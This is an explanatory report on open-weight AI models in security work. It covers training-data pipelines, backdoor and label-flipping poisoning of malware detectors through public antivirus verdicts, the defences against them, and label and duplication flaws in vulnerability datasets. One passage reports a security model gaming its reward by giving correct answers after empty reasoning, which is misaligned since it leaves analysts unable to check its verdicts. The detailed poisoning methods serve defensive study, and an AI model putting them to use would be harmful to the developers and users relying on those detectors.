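# Poisoned and tampered open AI models in security work, and the leakage of sensitive training data

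## Open AI models in security work and the data behind them

Security teams use machine learning to sort files, source code, alerts and written reports, usually because there are far too many for people to read. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The result is a model, which consists mainly of its weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A security team can train such a model further on its own records. The team then depends on data that strangers collected, on its own data, and on the files that carry the weights from the developer.

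Security work includes four common jobs. Malware detection means deciding whether a file is harmful. Vulnerability finding means locating flaws in code that an attacker could exploit. In incident triage, analysts decide which alerts to handle first, and a model can gather context for each alert or draft a case note. Threat intelligence involves turning long reports about attackers into short summaries and lists of the attackers' techniques.

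Two kinds of model do these jobs. A small classifier takes in one item, such as a file or an email, and returns a score or one of a few categories. It learns from examples labelled with an answer, such as "malicious" or "benign". A language model produces free text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Most of its training text has no labels. Wrong labels cause a classifier to miss malware or raise false alarms. A language model can also put a plausible falsehood into a case note or repeat a passage from its training text.

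Malware detection relies heavily on classifiers, while writing summaries requires a language model. Both are used to find vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the networking company Cisco released Antares, a set of small models for locating vulnerable code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026). The models run on a team's own machines, and Cisco claims they outperform Gemini and GPT-class systems at far lower cost, according to Constantin's *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini* (2026). Some language models now also work as autonomous agents. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) introduced a benchmark in December that tests such agents on analysis, exploitation, defence and the repair of vulnerabilities.

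### Foundation-Sec-8B, from web crawl to release

Cisco released an earlier open-weight model, Foundation-Sec-8B, on 28 April 2025. Its base model, the downloaded model from which further training starts, is Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Cisco applied continued pretraining, which repeats the original next-token exercise on new text, here about security. The fullest account of that text is in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025).

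They collected it in two ways. A general crawler started from a list of security sites and followed links outward, but only from pages that passed a relevance test. Custom scrapers fetched known good sources, including sites that an ordinary crawler has trouble reaching. The general crawl produced more than 4 TiB of raw data. After extraction and cleaning, just under 25 GiB of text (5.1 billion tokens) remained, about 0.6 percent of the original volume.

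The first version of the relevance test accepted any page containing one of roughly 800 security terms, which let in a great deal of unrelated material. The second version was a small classifier. To train it, the Cisco team assembled 26,000 documents, half of them about security and half not, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to label them. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924 on documents held back for testing. F1 equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of accepted pages that are relevant and R is the share of relevant pages that the filter accepts. Since Gemini supplied the labels, the score mostly measures how well the classifier matches Gemini's labels, and it doesn't measure whether the accepted pages are true.

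Kassianik and colleagues also tested general quality filters on a sample of 1,000 documents and found that some of them removed pages the team particularly wanted to keep. These included entries from CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Such entries are full of version numbers and abbreviations, so a filter trained on ordinary prose rates them as poor English. The team dropped most of the filters. It had already decided not to start from FineWeb, a large public collection of cleaned web text, for much the same reason.

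Kassianik and colleagues devote one sentence to personal information, writing that they "followed best practices" to filter it out and to prevent training on private data. Their diagram of the pipeline labels this step as replacement. They do not specify which kinds of information the step covers, how it finds them, or how often it misses them. For the relevance filter, by contrast, they give the size of the training set and a test score.

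The extra training helped on the task closest to the collected text. Llama 3.1-8B scored 63.0 percent on a test that asks for the underlying type of weakness behind a known flaw, and accuracy rose to 72.0 percent after the extra training. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 61.7 to 59.3. The published evaluation measures skill and includes no test for memorization, a model's retention of specific training examples. The description of the data pipeline mentions no search for text planted on the web to mislead a model.

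Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps. Kassianik and colleagues do not name the sites where the crawl began. Cisco's model card, *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025), the descriptive page published with the model, attributes the data to public web sources and summarises the pipeline without mentioning personal information. In a later Cisco report, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a different figure for the amount of text, 8 billion tokens, and call the data "proprietary". The discrepancy may be innocent, but a buyer would ask about a similar one in the paperwork for a physical component.

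### RedSage and the inherited filter

RedSage, which a group at Khalifa University and the universities of Bonn and Milan presented in January 2026, is a useful comparison because its developers started from FineWeb, the dataset Cisco had rejected. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) describe training a classifier to pick security text out of FineWeb's roughly 15 trillion tokens. They mixed in general educational text, removed near-duplicates and split the result into 20 chronological chunks. They stopped after five chunks to save computing resources, which left 11.7 billion tokens for training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They also added 28,637 documents from hand-picked sources and a larger dump of pages from trusted security sites.

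Their results give some support to Cisco's doubts about FineWeb, at least for identifying weaknesses. In their own runs of the same weakness-identification test, Qwen's model scored 63.5 percent. Training on billions of tokens of filtered web text alone raised the score to 67.6 percent, while training on a modest amount of hand-picked material alone raised it to 78.6 percent.

Suryanto and colleagues relied on FineWeb's makers to remove personal data from RedSage's web text, so its cleanliness depends on a filter designed for general web pages. That filtering does not cover the pages they gathered themselves. Their ethics statement mentions "additional quality checks" to keep the data non-sensitive but gives no measured error rate. RedSage is still more open than Cisco's project, since Suryanto and colleagues committed to releasing data and code as well as weights, whereas they describe Cisco's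 dataset as closed. But they exclude copyrighted material from any public release unless the owners approve, so the public data may differ from what the model was trained on.

### Where faults enter

Data collection is the first weak point. A crawler that follows links takes in whatever passes its filters, so anyone who can publish a convincing page about security can add to the corpus. Sources published in good faith can also cause problems. In *MiST*, a paper on another family of security models, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) warn that security sources may contain personal information, sensitive operational details and disputed claims about who carried out an attack. They rewrote their source documents with a language model before training, but they point out that rewriting can preserve errors and sensitive details.

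The next step is labelling the data, which is increasingly done by another model. If the labelling model makes a consistent mistake, the new model learns to repeat it. A held-out test will not reveal the mistake if the same model labelled the test data.

Training can go wrong even when the data are sound. Yang and colleagues trained a version of Foundation-Sec-8B to write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it for correct final answers. Because the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model in early runs gave correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning. An analyst could not have used that reasoning to check a verdict. Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for such reasoning.

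Test scores can mislead in a similar way. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched public training sets for questions from common security tests. One set, Primus-Reasoning, contained exact matches for 83 percent of the questions in the weakness-identification test, which its makers had disclosed. A team that trained on the set without reading the documentation and then ran the test would get an inflated score, useless as a measure of the model's ability.

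After training, the developer packages the weights into files and uploads them to a model hub, a public site where people publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known. Other users then repackage the files. By April 2026, the Hugging Face page for Foundation-Sec-8B listed seven further-trained versions, two merges with other models and 16 quantizations, which are copies with the weights rounded to fewer digits so that they fit on smaller machines. Mungert's *Foundation-Sec-8B-GGUF* is one such conversion, in a different file format. Such conversions are ordinary and useful, but a converted file cannot match Cisco's original byte for byte, so users can no longer check its integrity by simply comparing the two.

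Anyone downloading a model therefore chooses a publisher as well as a model. Another Hugging Face account hosts a page that copies the text of Cisco's model card, including the line naming Cisco as developer. The copied text provides no evidence about the weights stored with it. A model's family name can also be a poor guide to where its weights came from. In a study of model ancestry, Cisco (2026) notes that some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family use weights from Alibaba's Qwen, while others use weights from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA itself.

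The team's own data enter during fine-tuning, which is further training of a base model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In its launch announcement, Cisco encouraged customers to extend Foundation-Sec-8B with their own telemetry (the activity records that computers and networks generate), detection rules and threat intelligence. Such records often include user names, internal addresses and customers' details. Foundation-Sec-8B, which is itself derived from Llama, then becomes the base for the customer's model, which inherits any problems introduced earlier.

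The last stage is use. Foundation-Sec-8B's training data end on 10 April 2025, and Cisco warns in the model card that the model may have difficulty recognising new attacks. Cisco also advises against using it to make security decisions autonomously and asks that qualified people review its output.

### False, unrepresentative, altered or disclosed

These faults differ in ways that affect the remedy, but people often call them all "bad data" or "a compromised model". Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on three years of its own incident tickets.

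Some tickets may be wrong. For example, an analyst may have closed a real intrusion as harmless, which teaches the model to dismiss similar ones. Deliberately adding false or crafted examples to the data is called data poisoning. Even if every ticket is accurate, the collection may be unrepresentative. If nearly all the tickets concern office laptops, the model will have little basis for judging an alert from a cloud server. The tests that teams consult can also be unrepresentative. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that common security benchmarks focus heavily on application security and contain comparatively little on security operations, which includes triage.

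Even if the tickets are accurate and well balanced, the model may misbehave because someone altered its weights or the files around them before the team downloaded them. Such a change can install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. Poisoned training data can also install one. Even when the data is correct, the weights are untouched and the model's answers are good, a user may still get the model to disclose training data, such as a customer's name from an old ticket. This disclosure is more harmful when the records are accurate.

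Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. Correcting labels does not remove the customer's name. A digital signature can show that a file is the one Cisco published, but not that Cisco's crawl was free of planted pages. Removing names does not make up for the missing cloud servers. Cleaning can also create a new problem, as it nearly did when the quality filters discarded CVE and ATT&CK entries from Cisco's corpus.

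### Why teams choose open models, and what they must check

The main attraction of open models is that a security team can run them on its own hardware, without sending incident reports or unpublished vulnerabilities to an outside provider, and can work on a network with no internet connection. Ovadia and colleagues write that privacy-sensitive environments typically require this. Cost is another reason, since some open models, RedSage for example, run on consumer-grade graphics cards. Teams can also adapt an open model freely and keep using the same version for as long as they like. Much of this case comes from developers who offer such models, though *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) also attributes adoption to cost, privacy and control.

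Raw ability is a weaker reason. In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, Foundation-Sec-8B averaged 53.5 percent across security tests and RedSage 56.5, against 61.2 for GPT-5.4-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI. Their own eight-billion-weight model, MiST-8B, reached 61.7, so a local model can match a small closed one. They did not test incident triage or log analysis, so a team that wants a model for those jobs has to test it on its own cases.

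Being able to inspect an open model is an advantage, but a more limited one than the word "open" suggests. Anyone with the weights can query the model without limit and compare it with the models it is supposedly derived from. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit makes this comparison by examining two models' architecture, tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) and weights, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). However, shared ancestry doesn't establish that a model is safe, and the weights come with no readable list of the documents used to train it.

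A team that adopts an open model therefore has to check for itself who published the files, whether anyone changed them, which base model was used, what the developers disclosed about their data, and whether its own records are accurate, balanced and fit to train on. Many teams skip some of these checks. Help Net Security reports that enterprises rarely keep records of how they alter models after download, so they have few ways to confirm what they are running. Developers do not promise to have done this work for them either. Suryanto and colleagues, for example, release RedSage for research and advise against using it in live security operations without additional safeguards, which they leave to whoever deploys it.

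## Malware detectors trained on manipulated antivirus verdicts

Most malware detectors get their training labels from antivirus engines, the scanning programs inside antivirus products, much as Cisco's relevance filter got its labels from Gemini. VirusTotal, a public scanning service, runs files submitted by anyone through more than 70 engines and reports which engines flag each file. Subscribers to its data feeds can download the files with the verdicts. A developer building a training set labels a file malicious if many engines flag it and harmless if few or none do.

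Developers train on antivirus verdicts because they need far more labelled files than analysts can examine. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) puts the number at tens to hundreds of millions. Detectors also lose accuracy as software changes, even with no attacker involved, so vendors keep collecting files and retraining. Public datasets pass the verdicts on to other developers. EMBER, a widely used collection of measurements from 1.1 million Windows files, labels a file malicious only if at least 40 engines on VirusTotal flagged it. Its makers released it with a trained detector, and anyone who downloads the dataset or the detector inherits the engines' judgements.

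Antivirus companies encountered planted files well before researchers studied the effect on machine learning. Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that someone it still had not identified uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, causing false alarms at several vendors. According to Reuters, Kaspersky's own products wrongly flagged files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. Kaspersky was responding to a Reuters story in which former employees accused it of doing the same to its rivals, which it denied. Krebs on Security (2015) reported, from interviews with the head of Dr.Web, a competitor, that Kaspersky and Dr.Web had both experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted other firms' verdicts.

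### Poisoning with correct labels

Severi and colleagues introduced the idea of attacking a learning detector through these feeds in a paper at the 2021 USENIX Security conference. They assumed that an attacker could upload files but could not control the labels, because several independent engines assign them. Their attack therefore leaves every label correct, so researchers call it clean-label poisoning. The attacker uploads harmless programs that share an unusual combination of properties. The engines correctly label them harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmlessness. Later the attacker gives malware the same combination, which acts as a backdoor trigger.

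Severi and colleagues tested this by poisoning 6,000 of EMBER's 600,000 training files, or 1 percent. When they could set any property the detector measured, the poisoned detector caught less than 3 percent of the malware carrying the trigger, while a clean detector had caught all of it. Real files can't be changed so freely. When the researchers were limited to the 17 properties their tool could change in a Windows program, the detector still caught between 56 and 83 percent, depending on how they chose the trigger. More than a third of the malware they altered also lost its malicious function.

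The choice of trigger also affected how well defences worked. When the trigger used values that stood out, a filter that looks for outliers removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 clean ones. When the trigger copied a pattern already common in harmless software, the same filter found only 204 of the 6,000. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off between evading the detector and evading the filter in October, on a 120,000-file sample of EMBER. Rare values got 98 percent of triggered malware past the detector, but the filter removed every poisoned example. Values that commonly occur together in harmless software succeeded 87 percent of the time, and the filter removed none of the poisoned examples. These results apply to an attacker who poisons harmless programs that already resemble malware,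 and Utomo and colleagues changed lists of measurements without altering any actual files, so success in practice could be lower.

### Changing the verdict itself

Attackers have more control over the labels than Severi and colleagues assumed. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) hid small pieces of known malware inside harmless Android apps, where the malware never ran. VirusTotal's engines flagged all 160 of the altered apps that the team uploaded, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each app. This is label poisoning, because harmless apps are labelled "malicious". As a control, the team unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. The method could not get malware labelled as harmless, and it relied on hiding the added pieces in a part of the app that common Android detectors ignore.

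In September 2026 Yang, Wang and colleagues, a group based at Nankai University in China, removed both restrictions with an attack they call Bi-Iocane (*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, 2026). (The first author is not the Yang of the Cisco reports.) Bi-Iocane exploits a difference in how the two kinds of software judge a Windows program.

Antivirus engines rely heavily on signatures, which are specific byte sequences that analysts have seen in earlier malware, and they raise an alarm when a file contains one. A machine-learning detector usually summarises the whole file, for example by counting how often each byte value occurs or by describing how the program is laid out. Changing a few bytes can therefore create or break a signature match while barely changing this summary.

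The attacker needs to alter a copy of a file so that the antivirus engines label it differently from the original, while the detector's summary of it stays nearly the same. The detector then trains on this copy, which looks almost identical to the original but has the opposite label.

Suppose an attacker wants a detector to classify a particular piece of malware as benign. The attacker alters a copy until antivirus engines stop flagging it, makes a batch of slightly different versions, and uploads them to the scanning service, as any user can. A developer later downloads them as training data, along with their "benign" labels. After training on enough of them, the detector also classifies the original malware as benign, so the attacker doesn't have to change it. This is the main practical difference from a backdoor, which requires the attacker to build a trigger into every piece of malware.

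Yang and colleagues call this aim evasion, and it exposes the people the detector protects. In defamation, the opposite aim, the attacker makes copies of a harmless program look malicious to the engines, so that the trained detector blocks the genuine program. This hurts the program's maker and users. An attacker can pursue either aim without knowing the detector's design or having access to the developer's systems.

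### What Yang and colleagues measured

The experiment used 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malicious, and set aside 70% for training. Yang and colleagues ran 13 commercial and free antivirus engines on their own machines, including Microsoft Defender, Kaspersky and ClamAV. They trained eight detectors, which between them used six ways of representing a file, including raw bytes, program structure, instruction sequences and images. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that the engines and the clean detectors had all classified correctly.

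Disguising malware by changing less than one byte in ten thousand worked on 91 percent of files for the average antivirus engine and on 83 percent for Microsoft Defender, the most resistant. Making harmless software look malicious worked for 10 of the 13 engines, with an average success rate of 86 percent, but failed entirely for ESET, F-Prot and Avira.

For the main test, Yang and colleagues pooled the verdicts of the 13 engines and labelled a file harmless only if none of them flagged it. They then added between 5 and 100 poisoned files per target to the training set and retrained the detectors from scratch. An attack succeeded if a detector misjudged the original, unaltered target. The third column gives each share as a number of files in a training set of one million.

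| Poisoned files per target | Share of training set | Files in one million | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 40 | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 70 | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 150 | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 300 | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 600 | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The main result, the last figure in the table, is an average success rate of 92.08 percent with 0.06 percent of the training data poisoned for each target. Evasion succeeded more often (96.66 percent) than defamation (87.50 percent). Yang and colleagues think this is because making many engines raise a false alarm takes larger changes, which make the copies less like the original.

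The estimate of 600 poisoned files in a million is for a single target. The experiment attacked 60 targets at once, so poisoned files made up 3.7 percent of the training set, equivalent to about 37,000 in a million. Yang and colleagues also tried two targets one at a time, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With about 100 poisoned files, all eight detectors misjudged each of them, so the attack does not depend on the larger total. The estimate of 600 assumes that an attacker needs a constant share of the training set. The experiment used a training set of only one size, so the true number for a million files could be higher or lower.

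Poisoning barely changed the detectors' overall scores. Average F1 was 97.43 percent before poisoning and fell by at most 0.15 points, when the labels came from Defender alone. With labels from all 13 engines, it fell by up to 0.12 points. Individual detectors' scores changed by up to about half a point. Stable scores are weak evidence that a detector is safe. The test set held about 48,000 files, so misjudging 60 of them would change the share of correct answers by about an eighth of a percentage point. A developer who looks only at the overall score would probably attribute that to ordinary variation between training runs.

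Standard defences did not help much either. Yang and colleagues tried six, most of which discard the training files that look most suspicious. Against the most effective defence, the 13-engine version of the attack still succeeded 82.14 percent of the time, although the eight detectors' separate results average slightly higher, at 82.9 percent. The filters could have removed more of the poison, since they discarded 5 percent of each class and the poison made up less than 4 percent of the data. They mostly discarded the wrong files, because a poisoned copy of an ordinary program looks like an ordinary program.

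Lan and colleagues had found the same problem on Android with a defence that compares each file's label with those of its nearest neighbours. The poisoned copies were one another's neighbours and all carried the same false label, so the comparison showed no mismatch. The defence also made detectors much worse when there was no attack. In one setting, it cut the share of malware that a clean detector caught from 59 percent to 12 percent.

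### How far the evidence goes

Yang and colleagues placed the poisoned files directly in the training set instead of testing a real developer's data collection, so the success rates assume that a developer downloads and keeps them all. They also assume that the verdicts have already changed, because the 60 targets were files whose altered copies had received flipped labels. A single alarm was enough to label a file malicious, so an attacker starting from an arbitrary piece of malware would have to get past all 13 engines at once, while defamation would require triggering only one.

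In a more realistic live trial, Yang and colleagues uploaded 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered pieces of malware to VirusTotal, along with the originals. The alterations raised the average for harmless programs from no detections to 25.9. Many dataset builders treat about ten detections as proof of malware, so the average altered harmless program would enter their training sets as malicious. The average for malware fell from 52.4 detections to 29.4, still well above that threshold. By their own rough estimate, misleading all 70 or so engines would still require only small changes, but they did not test this.

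The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for defamation than for evasion, and even defamation depends on the developer's rule. Under EMBER's threshold of 40 engines, neither a program with 26 detections nor altered malware with 29 would count as malicious, though the malware would hardly count as harmless either. A developer who set a strict threshold at each end and discarded everything in between would have excluded the average file from this trial. That rule would also discard real malware that only some engines recognise, which is often the newest.

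Evasion is also limited because the antivirus engines recognised every malicious target before the attack, and poisoning a separate detector does not change them. A company that runs a conventional antivirus product alongside its machine-learning detector would still catch the original malware.

### Detectors that retrain on a live feed

Two studies from the Czech Technical University in Prague, both from May 2026, examined the effects of mislabelled files in a training set. In both, the researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves, so the results cover the damage an attack could do but not how likely one is.

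Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, began with malware that automatic tools had modified to evade detectors. A clean detector missed 26.1 percent of it. They then labeled some of the modified malware "benign" and added it to the training data. When these files made up 0.5 percent of the data, the retrained detector missed 92.8 percent, while its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996.

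The resemblance to Bi-Iocane's 92.08 percent is a coincidence. Košťál and Jureček measured how much of a broad collection of modified malware got through, while Yang and colleagues measured how many chosen, unmodified targets did. The jump from 26 to 93 percent is also partly due to narrow training data. The training set covered only 17 malware families and had many near-identical files, and Košťál and Jureček believe the detector had fitted them too closely. It caught only 28 percent of the malware in their second, more varied collection. A detector trained on the varied collection already missed 72.9 percent of modified malware before any poisoning, which left much less room for an increase.

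Their most useful finding for a security team is that the same files, when correctly labeled as malware and added to the training data, made the detector better at catching modified malware. On the narrow collection, the benefit remained when a tenth of the added files were mislabeled, but adding the files did harm when a fifth were. Collecting difficult samples can therefore help or hurt a team, depending on how accurately it labels them.

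*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) models a company that updates its malware detector from an incoming stream of files. The share of malware the detector caught fell from 94.7 to 86.0 percent when lightly altered malware labelled as harmless made up 2.85 percent of the data. Performance stayed stable when the altered malware was labelled correctly. More heavily altered malware reduced that share by less than two percentage points, even at 5 to 7 percent of the data.

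The 8.7-point loss probably overstates the damage. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless files wrongly flagged, also fell from 3.2 to 0.9 percent. The detector's ability to rank malware above harmless files, averaged over all possible cut-offs, hardly changed. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from a stricter cut-off for raising an alarm, which the company could reset. Dolejš and colleagues used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of retraining. Real feeds run continuously, and none of these studies measured whether small amounts of poison build up over many rounds of retraining.

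### Protecting the supply of labels

If the poisoned files look normal, the defender has to examine where the labels came from. Yang and colleagues advise treating antivirus verdicts as only one piece of evidence and recording which files arrived through public uploads. They recommend a second check whenever engines disagree, the number of detections is close to the threshold, or a label suddenly changes. This check can come from an analyst or from a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the file and records what it does.

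A sandbox should expose defamation well, because the altered program still behaves harmlessly. It is less reliable against disguised malware, because the poisoned copies only have to be collected, not run, and a broken file does nothing harmful in a sandbox. A team should therefore set aside files that fail to run instead of accepting them as harmless. Such files do reach public services. An AI Vulnerability Database record (AVID, 2023) describes machine-made variants of a single ransomware file on VirusTotal that were counted as members of the same ransomware family, even though some could not run.

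Adding more antivirus engines provides less independence than it appears to, because vendors watch one another. The former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that Microsoft was a target partly because many smaller security companies follow its lead.

A team can hold new files for some weeks, scan them again and train only on those whose verdicts have settled, which allows time for antivirus engines' mistakes to be corrected. Košťál and Jureček note that EMBER's 2024 edition includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal initially missed. A developer who had collected them on the first day could have labelled them harmless. Waiting probably helps less against defamation, since the fragment that triggers detection stays in the file. Waiting also delays training on new threats. Yang and colleagues list repeated scanning among the safeguards they have yet to test.

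Bi-Iocane floods the training set with near-copies of one program, so limiting how much any one source can contribute is a direct defense. Attackers can easily get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. It is better to group similar files, whoever sent them, and cap the number of files in each group or the group's weight in training. The cap has to be low, because five poisoned files per target still gave Yang and colleagues a 56 percent success rate. In a simulation by Lan and colleagues, five false examples were enough to make most of their Android detectors flag the TikTok app as malware when the detectors ran at a 1 percent false-positive rate. At a stricter rate of 0.1 percent, five examples had no effect on two of the detectors.

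The remaining safeguard is a trusted holdout set of files that are never used to train the detector and whose labels do not come from the public feed. Severi and colleagues point out that security companies often have internal collections that could serve this purpose. Such a set can also be used to train a gatekeeper. Dolejš and colleagues built three small models on separate data, each examining different properties of a file, and admitted a new file only when all three agreed. This blocked 95.6 percent of the most heavily altered malware, but also 15.5 percent of legitimate files. On a feed of 100,000 clean files a day, that would leave 15,500 for someone to review or discard. The 95.6 percent figure does not cover the lightly altered files that did the most damage, although Dolejš and colleagues report that the gatekeeper readily detected changes of that kind too.

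A holdout set can reveal a targeted attack only if it contains the targets. A team can list the programs it must not block, such as its own software and its customers' main applications, and compare the old and new detectors' verdicts on each one before every release. That would reveal most defamation that matters to the team. Lan and colleagues also suggest that antivirus companies exempt known programs that still carry their maker's original digital signature, which altered copies lose. Evasion is harder to test for because the attacker chooses the malware, while the defender can only include samples that analysts have already confirmed.

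## Vulnerability and malware detectors trained on biased or incomplete data

A detector can learn the wrong patterns even when nobody has tampered with its labels. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a catalogue of common research mistakes, describes two ordinary causes. Sampling bias means that the collected data do not represent what the detector will face in use, and label inaccuracy means that the labels are wrong or unstable. Developers usually take their test data from the same collection, so the test shares these faults and overstates the detector's performance. PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions for training and testing vulnerability detectors, shows how large the error can be.

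### PrimeVul and the fall from 68 to 3 percent

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, fine-tuned StarCoder2, an open-weight code model with seven billion parameters, to decide whether a function contains a vulnerability. When trained on BigVul, an older and widely used dataset, the model reached an F1 score of 68.26 percent on BigVul's test functions. The same trained model scored only 3.09 percent on PrimeVul, a dataset they had built to correct BigVul's defects. Training on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score only to 18.05 percent.

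| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Vulnerable functions missed | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 69.14% | 35.23% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% | 0.89% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% | 2.30% |

The fourth column shows how the model performs when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5 percent of harmless functions. By that measure, it already performed poorly on BigVul. The last column comes from a stricter test, in which the model sees a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately and must flag only the vulnerable one.

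Wrong labels account for part of the inflated score. BigVul is built from commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that fixed known vulnerabilities, and every function those commits changed is labelled vulnerable. But programmers often edit other functions while repairing a flaw. One fix to the Zstandard compression library changed four functions, all labelled vulnerable in BigVul. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, traced the flaw to one of them. The commit had only added debugging messages to the other three. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier manual check of a sample of functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, in which only 25 percent actually were.

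Such labelling mistakes raise a model's score when they occur in both the training and the test data, because a model that learns them is marked correct for repeating them. Zhang and Chen measured this with CodeT5, a smaller code model trained on BigVul. The same model had an F1 of 88 percent against the original labels and 61 percent against corrected ones. It still caught 83 percent of the vulnerable functions, but the share of its alarms that were right fell from 94 to 48 percent. The corrected test set also leaves out duplicates and undecided cases, but F1 recovered to 82 percent when the relabelled functions were removed instead of counted as harmless, so most of the fall came from those functions. The model had apparently learned to recognise code that programmers touch during a repair.

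Duplicates also helped models score well on tests, since a model can remember functions it saw in training. In BigVul, 12.7 percent of the vulnerable functions in the test set were exact copies of functions in the training set. Another dataset, DiverseVul, had already been deduplicated, but 3.3 percent of the vulnerable functions in its test set still had copies in the training set, mainly because the duplicate check missed copies that differed in spacing. Ding and colleagues therefore removed spaces and line breaks before comparing functions.

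The remaining problem is leakage through time, because the usual BigVul split assigns functions to training and testing at random. Programmers often repair the same flaw in several functions at once, so the model may train on some of these repairs and be tested on the others. A random split can even put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set. Ding and colleagues instead sorted PrimeVul by date, trained on the oldest 80 percent, tested on the newest 10 percent, and never divided a commit between training and testing.

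PrimeVul also uses stricter labels. It counts a function as vulnerable only if the security commit changed no other function, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it. Manual checks found 86 percent of labels correct under the first rule and 92 percent under the second. Zhang and Chen later confirmed 92 percent of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels and 40 percent of BigVul's.

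Ding and colleagues made all these changes at once, so their result does not show how much each one contributed. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 even for an unchanged detector. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), vulnerable functions make up 4.5 percent of BigVul and 2.9 percent of PrimeVul. For a detector with about as many misses as false alarms, that difference would lower an F1 of 68 percent to about 62, so the other causes would account for nearly all of the fall.

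Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, does not reveal the failure. StarCoder2 trained on PrimeVul classified about 97.0 percent of the test functions correctly, but a program that called every function harmless would have scored about 97.3 percent.

### Newer models on PrimeVul

The paired test remains hard for newer models. For *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs in September. Grok 4.3 judged 18 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 17 percent for the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent for GPT-5.2.

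Tossing a coin for each function would get 25 percent of pairs right, but these models are not worse than chance. They give both versions of a function the same answer more often than a coin would. A model that flags every function with probability *p*, repaired or not, will judge a pair correctly with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and get it exactly backwards with the same probability. A model that notices repairs should be right more often than backwards. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, about two-fifths of them from PrimeVul, GPT-5.2 was right on 11.1 percent and backwards on 1.9 percent, so it noticed some repairs. It flagged both versions in 82 percent of pairs. For 37 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested on this set, they could not distinguish the gap between these two rates from zero.

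GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score of the seven models on the larger set, at 67.2 percent. A program that flagged every function would have scored 66.7 percent, because half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable. A buyer comparing F1 scores on such a test would mostly learn which model flags the most functions.

The wording of the question also matters. Ovadia and colleagues ran the paired test on Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, with models' separate reasoning modes switched off. The model judged no pairs correctly when asked for a direct answer and 17.8 percent when asked to reason step by step first.

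Some of the difficulty comes from the test data. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports a manual check of PrimeVul functions, which found that many lacked the surrounding code needed to judge them. For example, a function that copies data without checking its length is safe if every caller checks first. *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a function from the mruby language project that appears twice in PrimeVul with identical code. One copy is labeled harmless because it repairs one vulnerability, and the other is labeled vulnerable because of a different one, so a detector that sees only the function cannot match both labels.

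Wang and Huang report a much higher paired score, 64.4 percent, for a system called Phoenix, which writes a security requirement for each pair and then judges each version against it. To write the requirement, Phoenix reads the vulnerable and fixed versions, the published description of the vulnerability and the programmer's note on the fix. A team searching for unknown flaws has only the vulnerable version, so the score measures how well models check code against a known requirement.

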